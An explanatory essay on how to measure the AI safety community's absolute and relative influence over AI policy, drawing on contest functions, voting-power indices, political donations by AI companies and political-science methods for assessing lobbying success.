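# Measuring the AI safety community's absolute and relative leverage over AI policy

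## What do absolute and relative leverage mean, and whose leverage is being measured?

The AI safety community is the loose collection of people and organisations whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or people losing control of an AI system. Some members do technical research. Others work on policy by briefing officials, drafting bills, taking jobs in government and, in the United States, spending money on election campaigns. AI companies, investors, trade unions and civil-rights groups also want to shape AI policy, and some of them have far more money and staff than the safety community.

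A group can grow quickly while its share of the field shrinks. By one count, AI safety had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, or 2.75 times as many. FTEs combine part-time work into whole jobs. Suppose the total number of people working on all sides of AI policy had grown by 2025 to 5.5 times its 2022 level. The community's share would then have halved, even though every organisation in it could have reported record hiring.

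Absolute leverage is how much policy the community can change with its resources, regardless of what others have. Relative leverage is the community's influence compared with that of everyone else trying to shape the same policy. An adviser who gets one clause of a bill rewritten has the same absolute leverage whether ten or a hundred other lobbyists worked on the remaining clauses, but a much smaller share of the lobbying in the second case. Measuring relative leverage also requires choosing a total to compare the community's resources against, such as all AI investment or all AI lobbying. The same community can be a tiny fraction of the investment and a respectable share of the lobbying.

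*It's All Relative* (Newmark and Nownes, 2017) distinguished absolute from relative influence in a survey of lobbyists in American states. Each lobbyist rated the influence of their own organisation, of organisations with similar goals, and of opponents. The first rating is an absolute measure, and subtracting either of the others from it gives a relative one. If a lobbyist rates their own organisation at 6 in two successive surveys but raises the opponents' rating from 5 to 8, the absolute score stays the same while the relative score falls from plus 1 to minus 2. If allies had risen from 5 to 8 instead, the score relative to them would have fallen just as far, but the lobbyist might have welcomed the change. A relative score therefore means little without knowing who gained. All these ratings are perceptions, and lobbyists may overrate their own influence.

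### Resources, access, influence and agreement

Discussions of leverage often conflate a group's resources, its access to people, its effect on outcomes and its satisfaction with the result, which are separate things. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, note that scholars have understood power as control over resources, other actors or outcomes, and they reserve "influence" for control over political outcomes. Resources are whatever a group can use to sway someone else's choices, such as money, expertise or knowledge of what voters think. Their value depends partly on what rivals offer. When every group offers a politician the same thing, the politician can play them off against each other without being indebted to any of them.

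Access lies between having resources and changing a decision. Halpin and Fraussen (2017), in *Conceptualising the policy engagement of interest groups*, adopt a definition on which a group has access once it has passed a threshold controlled by a gatekeeper (a politician, civil servant or journalist). They distinguish this from involvement, which a group can choose for itself. For example, a group can respond to an open consultation on its own initiative, but needs a committee's invitation to appear as a witness. They also distinguish prominence, the standing of a group that officials take for granted as the voice of some cause, as British ministers do when they treat the National Farmers' Union and "the farm lobby" as the same thing. Few groups in any field reach that position. Access gets more study than influence because it helps a group towards influence and is often easier to measure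 than power, according to *Rethinking Interest Group Access* (2025), a conference panel outline from the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR).

Agreement with the outcome is the thing people most readily mistake for influence. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, set out a way of separating them that comes from the political theorist Brian Barry. Barry's "luck" is the probability that you get what you want without trying. "Decisiveness" is the amount by which trying raises that probability. It follows that

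probability of success if you try = luck + decisiveness.

A bill on AI transparency might pass with probability 0.6 if safety groups did not lobby for it and 0.7 if they did. It would probably become law, but their lobbying would add only 0.1 to the probability. For a harder bill, lobbying might raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.35. The groups would probably still lose, but their influence would be three times as large. Counting wins would therefore rank the two cases in the wrong order. Barry measures power by how much opposition an actor can overcome. To use Lukes and Haglund's example, Mexico does not become more powerful than Costa Rica by this measure just because its interests are closer to those of the United States.

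Lukes and Haglund think this scheme treats some power as luck. They are responding to the political scientist Keith Dowding, who extended Barry's idea and called capitalists "systematically lucky" because governments tend to serve them without being asked. Lukes and Haglund reply that governments depend on business for their electoral prospects, so business constrains politicians merely by carrying on as normal, and that a match between interests and outcomes that recurs year after year is hardly chance. Similarly, an AI developer whose data centres a government badly wants may get its way without hiring a lobbyist. A denominator built from lobbying budgets would then leave out much of the other side's influence.

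Dür and De Bièvre point out that a group will look more influential than it is if it happens to agree with the public, and less influential than it is if its opponents lobby back. Both errors can affect estimates of AI safety groups' influence, because voters tend to favour safety rules in polls and well-funded opponents campaign against those rules.

Six indicators recur in arguments about the community's leverage. Each can be given as a plain total or as a share.

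| Indicator | What it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Resources | Whether anyone in government listens to these people |
| Funding | Resources | How much of the money reaches policy work |
| Political spending | Resources, sometimes access | Whether the politicians would have voted the same way without it |
| Text adopted into law | Agreement | Whether lawmakers would have written the same thing anyway |
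| Government positions | Access | Whether the office-holder has any say, and uses it for this purpose |
| Citations in government documents | Prominence | Whether the cited work changed a decision or decorated one |

None of the six indicators measures influence itself. Halpin and Fraussen accept the view that researchers can assess influence properly only issue by issue, because they need to know who took which position and how each side lobbied. Quicker indicators are so common because this work is slow.

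### Where the community ends

Any total also depends on who counts as part of the community. The narrow count covers independent safety organisations and their donors. The wide count adds AI companies' safety staff and the money those companies spend on politics to promote safety.

The label "AI safety" is not a reliable guide to who belongs to the community. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay critical of the movement, says that people worried about human extinction first used the name and that factions with smaller concerns then took it over. Defining the community by main aim avoids some of this problem. That definition includes a university laboratory that works mostly on keeping advanced AI under control but never uses the phrase, and it excludes an office that uses the phrase for work on biased hiring software. At broad institutes, where a few researchers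 study catastrophic risk and their colleagues study something else, analysts still have to guess what fraction of the work to count.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is hard to classify because it builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world and also pays for advocacy in favour of regulating them. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced its second donation of the year to Public First Action, a group that educates the public about AI and works with politicians of both parties on safeguards. The terms of both gifts bar the group from using the money to influence any candidate's election. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) called the company an outlier in the industry, whose peers had backed political committees that stress innovation and oppose a patchwork of state rules.

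But Anthropic also has commercial interests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained the company's policy work by its mission to make AI benefit everyone and, in the same sentence, by its wish to maintain America's lead in AI. A person can sincerely hold both aims, but many in the community would call the second dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes a conventional political action committee, funded by employees, that will give to both parties. Large corporations use such committees to back candidates who suit their business. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* covers a personal gift to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The donations to Public First Action belong in the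 wide count. The chief executive's gift probably does too, because its purpose is AI regulation, even though the money is his own. The employee committee should stay out of the count until its spending shows a safety purpose.

OpenAI poses a different problem because it employs both safety researchers, whom the wide count includes, and a donor to the community's opponents. Axios lists OpenAI's Greg Brockman among the donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns for lighter regulation. The safety researchers have no control over how an executive spends his money.

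The choice of count can change the direction of a trend. If Anthropic doubles its political giving in a year when nothing changes at the independent organisations, only the wide count grows. *Have we already lost? (2026)*, a series of posts by a member of the community, contends that the community went "all-in" on Anthropic and lost its independence as a result. Other members think this is an exaggeration, at least for policy work. The charge is still a reason to use the narrow count, which shows roughly what would remain if Anthropic changed its position.

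### The argument about lost influence

The community was debating its relative influence by 2023. That year, two open letters on AI risk made headlines around the world, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton put their reputations behind warnings about the danger, and the British government announced a summit on AI safety. A post on one of the community's forums argued that almost anyone who wanted to work on the risk had until then ended up talking to the same small circle, but would soon have better-known people to turn to. The circle's relative influence was therefore falling, the post argued, and might already have peaked.

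The post's author still guessed that the newcomers' arrival was good on balance. Governments could pass laws, pay for research institutes and negotiate treaties, none of which the community could do alone, so slightly improving what such actors chose to work on might outweigh much of the community's own output. Early choices would also shape later ones, which made it urgent to befriend the newcomers, explain existing research to them and take their objections seriously, even if members' own projects suffered somewhat. On this view, the community loses relative leverage but gains absolute leverage because it can now work through people with real authority, provided they want the help. One reader replied that members would often be just some of the players, with nobody to guide, and the author had already acknowledged that influence might prove more zero-sum than the argument assumed.

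Governments then lost interest, which the post had mentioned only as a possibility. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the G7 group of large democracies acknowledged AI's risks in 2024 but focused almost exclusively on its benefits in 2025. The analysis attributes this shift chiefly to the Trump administration, and also to geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success.

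Anton Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* argued in 2025 that the methods of 2023 had permanently stopped working. In 2023 politicians knew that they knew little about AI, and safety advocates could include their warnings when they explained it. Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, whose meetings with such advocates led to a national AI safety institute and to the summit. Two years later politicians believed they understood the subject, and their aides could find out in one search which side an expert had taken in earlier fights. Leicht also argued that safety policy lacked the usual sources of political influence: voters who rank the issue high, a party that writes it into its platform, and measures uncontroversial enough to pass without a public quarrel. If Leicht is right, absolute leverage fell as well, because the same briefing from the same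 expert had less effect than in 2023.

*Have we already lost?* took up the question a year later. It defines losing as the point after which an AI catastrophe is likely and outside the community's control. According to the series, the plan in 2024 was to buy time through voluntary commitments by AI companies, use that time to get research out of AI systems, and turn the research into technical and policy solutions. Much of the governance part had failed. The author still answers no, for reasons that include the American public's distrust of AI, the survival of government safety institutes, European governments' greater willingness to defy Washington, and Anthropic's new ability to compete with the best AI companies. A commenter objected that losing "our control" is a poor test of defeat if other actors can still steer the outcome. The author's own list supports this objection, since neither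 American voters nor European governments belong to the community.

Another 2026 essay, *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, argues that the field is far from crowded. Its author estimates that most of the world's most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. An advocate who has the first such conversation with one of them may achieve a lot, even with a tiny share of the field. The author runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

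Someone deciding whether to act now or build capacity first needs both measures. The effect of a year's work can be modelled as resources multiplied by the policy change that each unit of resources produces. If an organisation can triple its resources by waiting, but each unit will then produce half as much change, waiting yields one and a half times the effect. If each unit will produce only a fifth as much, waiting yields three-fifths of the effect. Headcount and funding measure the first factor. A falling share of either is a possible warning that the second is shrinking, and a much more serious one if opponents are the ones growing. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* sets the deadline at the point when people working to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. That point may come gradually, and years before any AI holds power, so a career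 plan that is slow to produce results may produce them too late. There is also a case for patience. Jess Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends pursuing what is possible today while drafting policies for when political interest returns, perhaps after an accident. Leicht warns that minor victories in state legislatures can use up credibility the community will need for larger fights. Both kinds of patience assume that officials will still be willing to listen to the community when the opportunity comes.

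## When does a falling share mean less influence?

A community that loses share may lose influence, keep what it had, or gain some. The outcome depends on who else has grown and on how competing efforts shape policy decisions.

### The arithmetic of shares

Let x be the AI safety community's resources, counted in staff or dollars, and let y be everyone else's. The community's share is

s = x / (x + y).

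Suppose x grows at rate g and y at rate h. The total then grows at the average of the two rates weighted by size, which is sg + (1 − s)h. A fraction grows at the rate of its numerator minus the rate of its denominator, so the share grows at

g − [sg + (1 − s)h] = (1 − s)(g − h).

If a community makes up 10% of its field and grows by 20% a year while everyone else grows by 30%, its share shrinks at a relative rate of 9% a year. That is the 10-point gap in growth rates multiplied by 0.9, the fraction of the field outside the community. The formula is exact only for an instant, and after a full year of compounding the share is 9.3%. The community's own growth rate affects the decline only through the gap.

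When a group's share s is small, the share falls at almost the full gap in growth rates, because 1 − s is close to 1. A group with 90% of the field that grew ten percentage points more slowly than the rest would lose only 1% of its share a year. A small group's share also depends heavily on the largest actor's effort. If industry supplies 80 of the other 90 units and doubles its effort while everyone else's stays constant, a community with 10 units drops from 10% to 5.6% of the field. Whether that drop matters depends on what industry uses its extra 80 units for.

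### From shares to chances

Economists model fights over policy with contest functions, which turn each side's effort into its chance of winning. The most common one goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study how people compete for favours from government:

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r).

Here p is the community's chance of winning and r sets how strongly effort affects it. When r = 1, the community's chance equals its share of the effort. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes this version as perhaps the most studied contest function, and notes that each additional unit of effort helps less than the one before. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya treat r as a measure of noise. As r approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery that ignores effort, and as r becomes very large, the side with more effort always wins. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation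 and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with r above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with r below 1 "poor-rewarding".

Suppose the community doubles from 10 units to 20 while its rivals triple from 90 to 270. Suppose also that governments go from making ten comparable decisions on AI a year to making twenty.

| r | Chance per decision, before | Chance per decision, after | Expected wins from 10 decisions, before | Expected wins from 20 decisions, after |
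|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 21% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 10% | 6.9% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The chance of winning any one decision falls in every row because the rivals grew faster. The exponent affects only the size of the fall, which ranges from about a seventh of the original chance at r = 0.5 to more than half at r = 2. But the number of decisions has doubled. Both sides must spread their effort across more decisions, which leaves the odds on each one unchanged because only the ratio of efforts matters. At r = 1, the community can expect about 1.4 wins a year, up from one, even though its share has fallen by almost a third. At r = 2, the number of decisions would have to grow by a factor of 2.2 for the community to break even, so doubling is not quite enough.

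Total influence can therefore rise while the value of the next hire falls. At r = 1, one more unit of effort would have added about 0.09 expected wins a year at the start. After the growth it adds about 0.06, even with twice as many decisions to work on. Someone choosing between policy work and another career should look at the effect of an extra unit of effort rather than the total, which measures the community's overall position.

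A small group can also concentrate on a few decisions. Suppose the rivals spread their 270 units evenly over twenty decisions, at 13.5 each, while the community puts all 20 of its units into the two it cares about most. The community then supplies 43% of the effort on those two decisions, though only 6.9% of the effort overall. At r = 2, it has a 35% chance of winning each, or about 0.7 expected wins, compared with 0.11 if it spreads its units evenly over all twenty. At r = 1, the same concentration would cut its expected wins from 1.4 to 0.85. Concentrating also works less well if the rivals notice and shift their effort to the same decisions. Game theorists study this sort of choice in the Colonel Blotto game, where two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields.

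This assumes that only the ratio of the two sides' efforts matters, which may be false. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives both a ratio form and a form based on the difference between the efforts. If the difference is what matters, a side's position can worsen while its share stays the same. For example, if both sides double their efforts, from 10 and 90 to 20 and 180, the smaller side's share stays at 10% but the gap grows from 80 to 160.

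In another difference form, the value of the community's own work doesn't depend on its rivals' effort. Jia and colleagues describe a model in which a judge hears two parties, and each party's effort raises its probability of finding a piece of favourable evidence. Under some simplifying assumptions, a party's chance of winning is a constant plus its own probability of finding evidence minus the other party's. More effort by rivals lowers the community's chance of winning, but its own research still adds the same amount to that chance. If policymaking resembles this model, the community can lose more often even though each of its reports helps as much as before.

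There is little evidence for choosing between these forms. Jia and colleagues found only a small empirical literature that estimates contest functions, and the leading candidates were almost impossible to tell apart with real data, so any value of r for AI policy is a guess. They also note that researchers rarely observe effort itself and have to use proxies such as money or personnel, and that effort responds to how a contest is going. For example, a basketball team that has already secured first place in its division may stop trying so hard. In politics, one side's success could instead make its opponents try harder. If AI companies spend heavily against a safety bill because it looks likely to pass, the community's share of spending falls because of its own success.

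### When absolute size matters more

Some policy work takes a minimum number of people. A group that wants to change a bill has to notice it, read it, understand the procedure and offer usable wording before the committee votes. Doing only half of this achieves nothing. Suppose each side spends its first 8 units of resources on this overhead, and take r = 1 again. When the community grows from 10 to 20 units and its rivals from 90 to 270, the community's resources left for influence rise from 2 to 12 units and its rivals' from 82 to 262. The community's chance of winning rises from 2.4% to 4.4%, even though its share of total resources falls.

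The benefit shrinks with size. If every figure except the overhead were ten times as large, the community's chance would fall from 9.3% to 6.7%. So an organisation with three policy staff should probably worry about its headcount before its share. The same applies to a large organisation opening its first office in a new capital, where it incurs much of the overhead again.

Inertia has a similar effect. Many bills die without anyone having defeated them, and Jia and colleagues include a form that allows for this by adding a constant to the denominator:

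p = x / (k + x + y).

With k = 100, the community's chance rises from 5.0% to 5.1% in the same example. Rivals who want no new rules win whenever nothing happens, so the constant adds to their weight. Their effective weight grows from 190 to 370, slightly less than double, while the community's weight doubles. Much of the opposition to AI regulation wants no new rules, so its growth from 90 to 270 is less alarming than it looks, and it started out stronger than the 90 units suggest.

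Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, give another reason to look at absolute size. They try to explain why lobbyists of the US Congress spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a strange way to buy votes or change minds. They argue that legislators lack time. A member who wants to shape a bill has to write amendments, negotiate and win over colleagues, with a small staff and many other issues to deal with. A lobbyist who specialises in one subject can supply policy analysis, news of how other members are likely to vote, and labour. This help lets the legislator's office get more done without changing the legislator's opinions.

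How much more time the office spends on AI depends on the form of the help. If a lobbyist writes a speech that the member had already decided to give, the office may save six hours and spend only two of them on AI. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a simple grant, which the recipient can spend on anything. They think lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, where the recipient has to contribute something too. For example, a lobbyist suggests an amendment, the member likes it, and an aide drops other work to develop the details and build support, which shifts effort towards the lobbyist's issue. Their theory also predicts that public-interest groups with no campaign money and no mass membership, such as small AI policy organisations, will get access to like-minded legislators, because those legislators find good research useful.

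In this model, the two sides mostly help different legislators, so whom one side lobbies doesn't depend much on whom the other lobbies. If an industry association hires a hundred lobbyists, that does not reduce the hours of work a safety group saves its ally in Congress. The community's absolute capacity determines how much help it can give.

Relative size still affects what that help achieves. The ally's extra work has to overcome the extra work of opposing legislators, and Hall and Deardorff acknowledge that groups with more money can subsidise more of this work. They also expect lobbyists to target undecided members before a public vote whose result is in doubt. Both sides then compete for the same few people. A falling share should therefore hurt more before a close floor vote than while an ally is drafting the text.

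Allied groups can also reduce each other's influence. An aide can accept only so many offers of help, because each takes time away from other work, and a sixth memo making the same points as the first five adds very little.

### Why voting weight differs from voting power

Lobbyists rely on allies in the legislature for votes, and a bloc's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The standard way to show this is the Shapley–Shubik index, which Shapley and Shubik introduced in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). If voters back a bill one at a time, the pivotal voter is the one whose support first brings the total up to the quota needed to pass it. A voter's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal.

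If A and B have 49 votes each, C has 2, and a bill needs 51, any two of them can pass it. They can vote in six possible orders, and the pivotal voter in each is the one whose votes bring the total to at least 51. A is pivotal in BAC and CAB, B in ABC and CBA, and C in ACB and BCA. Each therefore has a third of the power, although C has only 2% of the votes. If A instead has 60 votes, B has 38 and C still has 2, A can pass anything alone, and B and C together cannot reach 51. A is then pivotal in all six orders, so B and C have no power, even though B has nineteen times as many votes as C.

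C's share was 2% in both cases, so its power changed only because the remaining 98% was divided differently. Similarly, a few safety-minded legislators can have a lot of influence when two large blocs are evenly matched and disagree about AI, but they can lose it as soon as one bloc wins a few more seats. Shapley and Shubik noted that small holders have more power per share than large ones when two large interests are equal, and suspected that such arrangements would be highly unstable.

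Luxembourg gained voting power in the Council of Ministers, where the governments of what is now the European Union vote on laws, even as its share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4% (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003, *A Priori Voting Power*). Under the Council's main voting rule in 1958, Luxembourg had 1 vote out of 17, and a proposal needed 12. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible because the other five countries had 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 votes, all even numbers. From 1973, after three countries had joined, Luxembourg had 2 votes out of 58, and a proposal needed 41. The four largest countries together had 40, so adding Luxembourg's votes to theirs could now pass a proposal. Felsenthal and Machover attribute such gains mostly to blunders in setting each country's number of votes.

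They also criticise the Shapley–Shubik index for treating power as a share of a fixed prize. Voters' scores always add up to 1, so the index can measure only relative power. They prefer Lionel Penrose's measure of absolute power, which is the probability that a voter could reverse the result by switching sides if all the others voted at random. Consider three voters with one vote each. Under majority rule, a voter is decisive when the other two split, which happens half the time. Under unanimity, a voter is decisive only when the other two both vote yes, which happens a quarter of the time. Each voter's Shapley–Shubik score is a third under both rules, but their Penrose score is twice as high under majority rule as under unanimity.

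Both measures ignore what voters want. Napel (2017) warns in *Voting Power* that they may therefore be little help in predicting a particular vote. C never matters if the two blocs of 49 always agree about AI, but decides every bill if they never agree. Anyone counting a community's allies in a legislature needs to know which other members might join them.

### Newcomers who want the same things

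When a new member joins a voting body, an existing member's power can increase even though its share of the votes falls. In *Power and size*, Brams and Affuso (1976) named this the paradox of new members and found instances in the US Electoral College and the Council of Ministers.

Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2007), in *The Paradox of New Members*, tested whether a player can gain influence while losing vote share. In their laboratory experiment, 160 students bargained in small groups over how to divide 120 points. In one version, three players had 3, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 5. The player with 3 votes could block anything, and theory predicted that this player would get 118 points on average and the others 1 each. In another version, a fourth player joined with 1 vote, and the threshold stayed at 5. The two players with 2 votes could now pass a proposal with the newcomer's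 help. Each one's share of the votes was lower, at 25% instead of 29%, but their predicted earnings rose to about 30 points each. Average earnings in the experiment moved in the direction the theory predicted. The newcomer was just as selfish as everyone else, and helped the weaker players only by giving them a way to pass proposals without the player who had 3 votes.

A newcomer with similar aims can help more directly. Suppose the community has 20 units of effort, its opponents have 120, and r = 1, so that each party's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The community's chance is 14%. A trade union federation then starts campaigning for AI safety laws with 60 units. The community's chance of winning with its own proposal falls to 10%, but the federation has a 30% chance, and the opponents' chance drops from 86% to 60%. If the federation's proposal contains everything the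 community wants, the community's chance of getting its way rises from 14% to 40%. If it contains half, the community can expect 10% plus half of 30%, or 25% of a full victory, up from 14%.

By the same formula, if the community gains nothing when its opponents win, a newcomer helps whenever its victory would give the community more than 14% of what it wants. That threshold equals the community's existing chance of winning, so a group with a 60% chance would lose from the arrival of a newcomer that offered only half of what it wanted. Small groups should therefore be much less selective about allies than dominant ones. This supports the 2023 forum post's favourable view of newcomers.

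The calculation assumes that the newcomer brings new effort. A new organisation that hires the community's staff and seeks funding from its donors adds less than its size suggests. Allies may also leave the work to one another. Jia and colleagues cite experiments in which people put in less effort when competing in a group than when competing alone. Opponents have the same problem, since an AI company gains from lighter rules whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying. Adding up the resources of every company that would prefer lighter rules will therefore overstate the opposition's effort.

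### Choosing a denominator

A useful test is to include money or people in the denominator if they would be used to influence the same decision regardless of what the community does. A lobbyist working against a bill on safety testing passes the test for that bill, but a colleague who handles copyright passes only if their employer would reassign them to the safety bill once it began to advance. Campaign money is harder to classify, because a super PAC can hold it back for months and then spend it against a bill's sponsor. Money that the super PAC could plausibly use in that way belongs in the denominator even before anyone spends it.

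Most investment in AI fails the test, because a dollar spent on chips can't be spent on lobbying. Investment can still sway politicians without any lobbying, for the reason Lukes and Haglund gave, but adding it to y would wrongly treat a dollar of construction as equal to a dollar of lobbying. It makes more sense to treat investment as part of the opponents' head start, like the constant k above, though nobody knows its size.

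Suppose 5 members of the community are working on a state bill. Compared with 100,000 employees of AI companies, their share is 0.005%. Compared with 1,000 lobbyists who work on any aspect of AI, it is about 0.5%. If only 40 people are working on this bill, including the 5, their share is 12.5%. If 15 of the other 35 also support the bill, its supporters make up half of everyone involved. Only the last two figures pass the test. Calculating them requires finding out who worked on the bill and what each person wanted, which takes far longer than looking up an investment total.

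## How do political scientists measure what a group has changed?

Finding out who worked on a bill and what each of them wanted is also the first step in finding out whether any of them changed it. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) gives three reasons why the remaining steps are harder. A group can work through several channels: it can talk to officials, campaign among the public, help to choose who holds office, or be a business whose investment governments want to keep. It may have to spend all its effort preventing something worse, so it can appear to have lost when it succeeded. It may also act before anyone publishes a proposal. Researchers have three main methods for dealing with these problems, but each misses some influence.

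### Process tracing

Process tracing reconstructs a decision step by step. The researcher establishes what the group wanted, how it pursued that goal, whom it reached, how those people responded, whether the decision reflected the group's wishes, and whether the group was satisfied. The evidence comes from documents, press reports and interviews. To show that a safety group was responsible for a reporting rule in an AI bill, for instance, a researcher would want the draft from before the group met the bill's sponsor, the memo it gave the sponsor, the next draft, and an aide's account of why the wording changed. The same evidence helps test rival explanations, such as a request from the sponsor's party leaders.

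Few cases leave such a complete record. In a prominent study covered by Dür's review, Maria Green Cowles credits the European Round Table of Industrialists with helping to bring about the Single European Act, the treaty that revived European integration in the 1980s. She points to the Round Table's access to key decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing of its activity. But all of this would also be true if governments had wanted the treaty for their own reasons and welcomed industrialists who agreed with them.

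More often, missing evidence leads the method to understate a group's influence. If the decisive conversation took place in private, a strict researcher finds a gap in the chain and concludes that the group had no influence. Interviews can fill the gap, but lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate, and officials have reasons to deny that anyone swayed them. Even a complete chain doesn't settle how much influence counts as a lot. Dür describes an oil shipping lobby that fought off a European compensation fund for oil pollution and got decisions moved to international bodies, as it wanted. The researcher who studied the case judged the lobby not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions, but Dür thinks one could just as well call it highly influential.

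Process tracing is also slow, so researchers can cover only a few decisions, and they tend to pick the most contested ones. Researchers who studied only the two or three most famous AI bills would learn little about how safety groups fare on a procurement rule that no newspaper covers.

### Attributed influence

Surveys are much quicker. Researchers list organisations and ask lobbyists to rate their own influence, as Newmark and Nownes did in American states, or ask lobbyists or outside experts to rate the influence of others. Respondents can consider every channel, including undocumented private conversations. But their answers measure perceptions and rarely show what a group changed. An overall rating also averages across issues, which hides the difference between a group that has some effect on every issue and one that dominates a single issue.

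Groups asked about their own influence may also exaggerate it to impress their members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In a survey on European trade policy that Dür cites, non-governmental organisations complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of non-governmental organisations. Experts have less at stake, but they may repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful.

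Lyons, McKay and Reifler's *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community* compares lobbyists' ratings of their success with actual policy outcomes. In earlier interviews, 776 US lobbyists had said how many of its objectives their client or organisation had achieved on up to five policy proposals. The researchers looked up whether each proposal had become law. Of the lobbyists whose preferred outcome had happened, 69% reported achieving most or all of their objectives, as did 32% of those whose preferred outcome had not.

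Some of that 32% may be accurate, since a lobbyist can lose the vote on a bill and still get its worst clause removed. So Lyons and colleagues also compared each lobbyist with others on the same side of the same issue. Those who earned more, lived in Washington or had worked in Congress were more likely to rate their success above their allies'. Lobbyists for public interest groups tended to underrate their own success. If the same biases hold today, a survey of AI lobbyists could make safety groups look weaker relative to companies than they are.

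### Preference attainment and the reversion point

Preference attainment compares what groups asked for with what they got. The researcher breaks a decision into specific questions, finds each group's position on them from its public submissions or from interviews, and records the outcome. The method captures the results of secret lobbying as readily as those of a public campaign, and it can be applied to many decisions. Its main weakness is that a group may get what it wanted without having influenced the decision, which Barry called luck.

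The method can be illustrated with a line on which 0 means no rules on AI developers and 100 means every large AI model needs a government licence. Suppose a safety group's ideal point is 90, an industry association's is 10, and the legislature passes a law at 40. The law is 50 points from the safety group's ideal point and only 30 from the association's, so the association seems to have won.

That comparison leaves out the reversion point, which is what happens if the legislature makes no decision. If G is a group's ideal point, O the outcome and R the reversion point, the group's gain from the decision is

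gain = |G − R| − |G − O|.

If there would otherwise have been no rules, R is 0. The safety group would have been 90 points from its ideal and is now 50 away, so it has gained 40. The association would have been 10 points away and is now 30 away, so it has lost 20 and would have preferred no law, even though the law is closer to its ideal than to the safety group's.

| | Safety group (ideal point 90) | Industry association (ideal point 10) |
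|---|---|---|
| Distance from the outcome at 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Gain if there would otherwise be no rules (R = 0) | +40 | −20 |
| Gain if a state law at 60 would otherwise stay in force (R = 60) | −20 | +20 |

In the last row, the new law is federal and replaces a stricter state law. Its text is the same, but now the safety group has lost and the association has gained. Current law is not always the right reversion point either, because a law with an expiry date lapses if nobody acts.

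*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) tested several such measures with simulations and European data. Which groups appeared successful depended on whether the measure included a reversion point, which is what would happen without a decision. Different ways of including it gave largely similar results, so researchers should worry more about identifying the reversion point than about the exact formula.

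Measuring only how close the outcome is to each actor's position especially underrates groups with extreme positions, because they can move an agreement a long way and still end up far from what they wanted. Dür discusses a method that compares actors two at a time and rates whichever was closer to the outcome as more influential. When its inventors applied it to the 1992 climate convention, it rated the United States as substantially less influential than the European Union or Japan, and only slightly more influential than the oil-exporting countries. Safety groups that ask for much more than any legislature is likely to pass would be underrated in the same way.

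A group's stated position may also differ from what it actually wants. If the outcome is 40 and the safety group asked for 90 as a bargaining tactic but would have been happy with 60, its true distance from the outcome is 20, not 50. Groups also care about some issues more than others. Dür gives the example of a group that succeeds on only 20% of issues, but on every issue it cares about most. A simple count would make that group look weak. Measuring how far lawmakers move during a debate also misses influence through elections, because a legislator who won office with a group's help may have agreed with it from the start.

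### Placing groups on a line by their words

Someone still has to decide where on the line each group belongs. Reading hundreds of submissions by hand is slow, and two readers may disagree. Klüver (2009), in *Interest group influence on EU policy-making*, used a computer program called Wordfish, which estimates positions from how often each text uses each word. The program assumes that the number of times word j appears in text i follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average of

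λ_ij = exp(α_i + ψ_j + β_j ω_i).

Here α_i adjusts for the length of the text and ψ_j for how common the word is overall. The text's position on the scale is ω_i, and β_j measures how strongly the word separates one end of the scale from the other. If β is 0.7 for the word "burden", a text one unit further along the scale than another of the same length would use "burden" about twice as often, because e^0.7 is about 2. For a word like "the", β should be close to zero. The program estimates all four sets of numbers from the word counts alone.

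Klüver applied this to consultations by the European Commission, the EU body that drafts its laws. The Commission publishes a consultation paper, groups send comments, and the Commission then issues a formal proposal. Klüver used Wordfish to place the paper, the comments and the preamble of the proposal on one scale, which showed whether the Commission had moved towards each group. The texts needed careful cleaning first because, for example, a group that copied the Commission's questions into its answer would have appeared to agree with the Commission.

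The scale has no fixed unit, so a distance on one issue can't be compared with a distance on another. Klüver avoided this problem by recording whether the Commission moved in a group's direction, whether the gap between them narrowed, and by what proportion it changed. The resulting scores agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.82.

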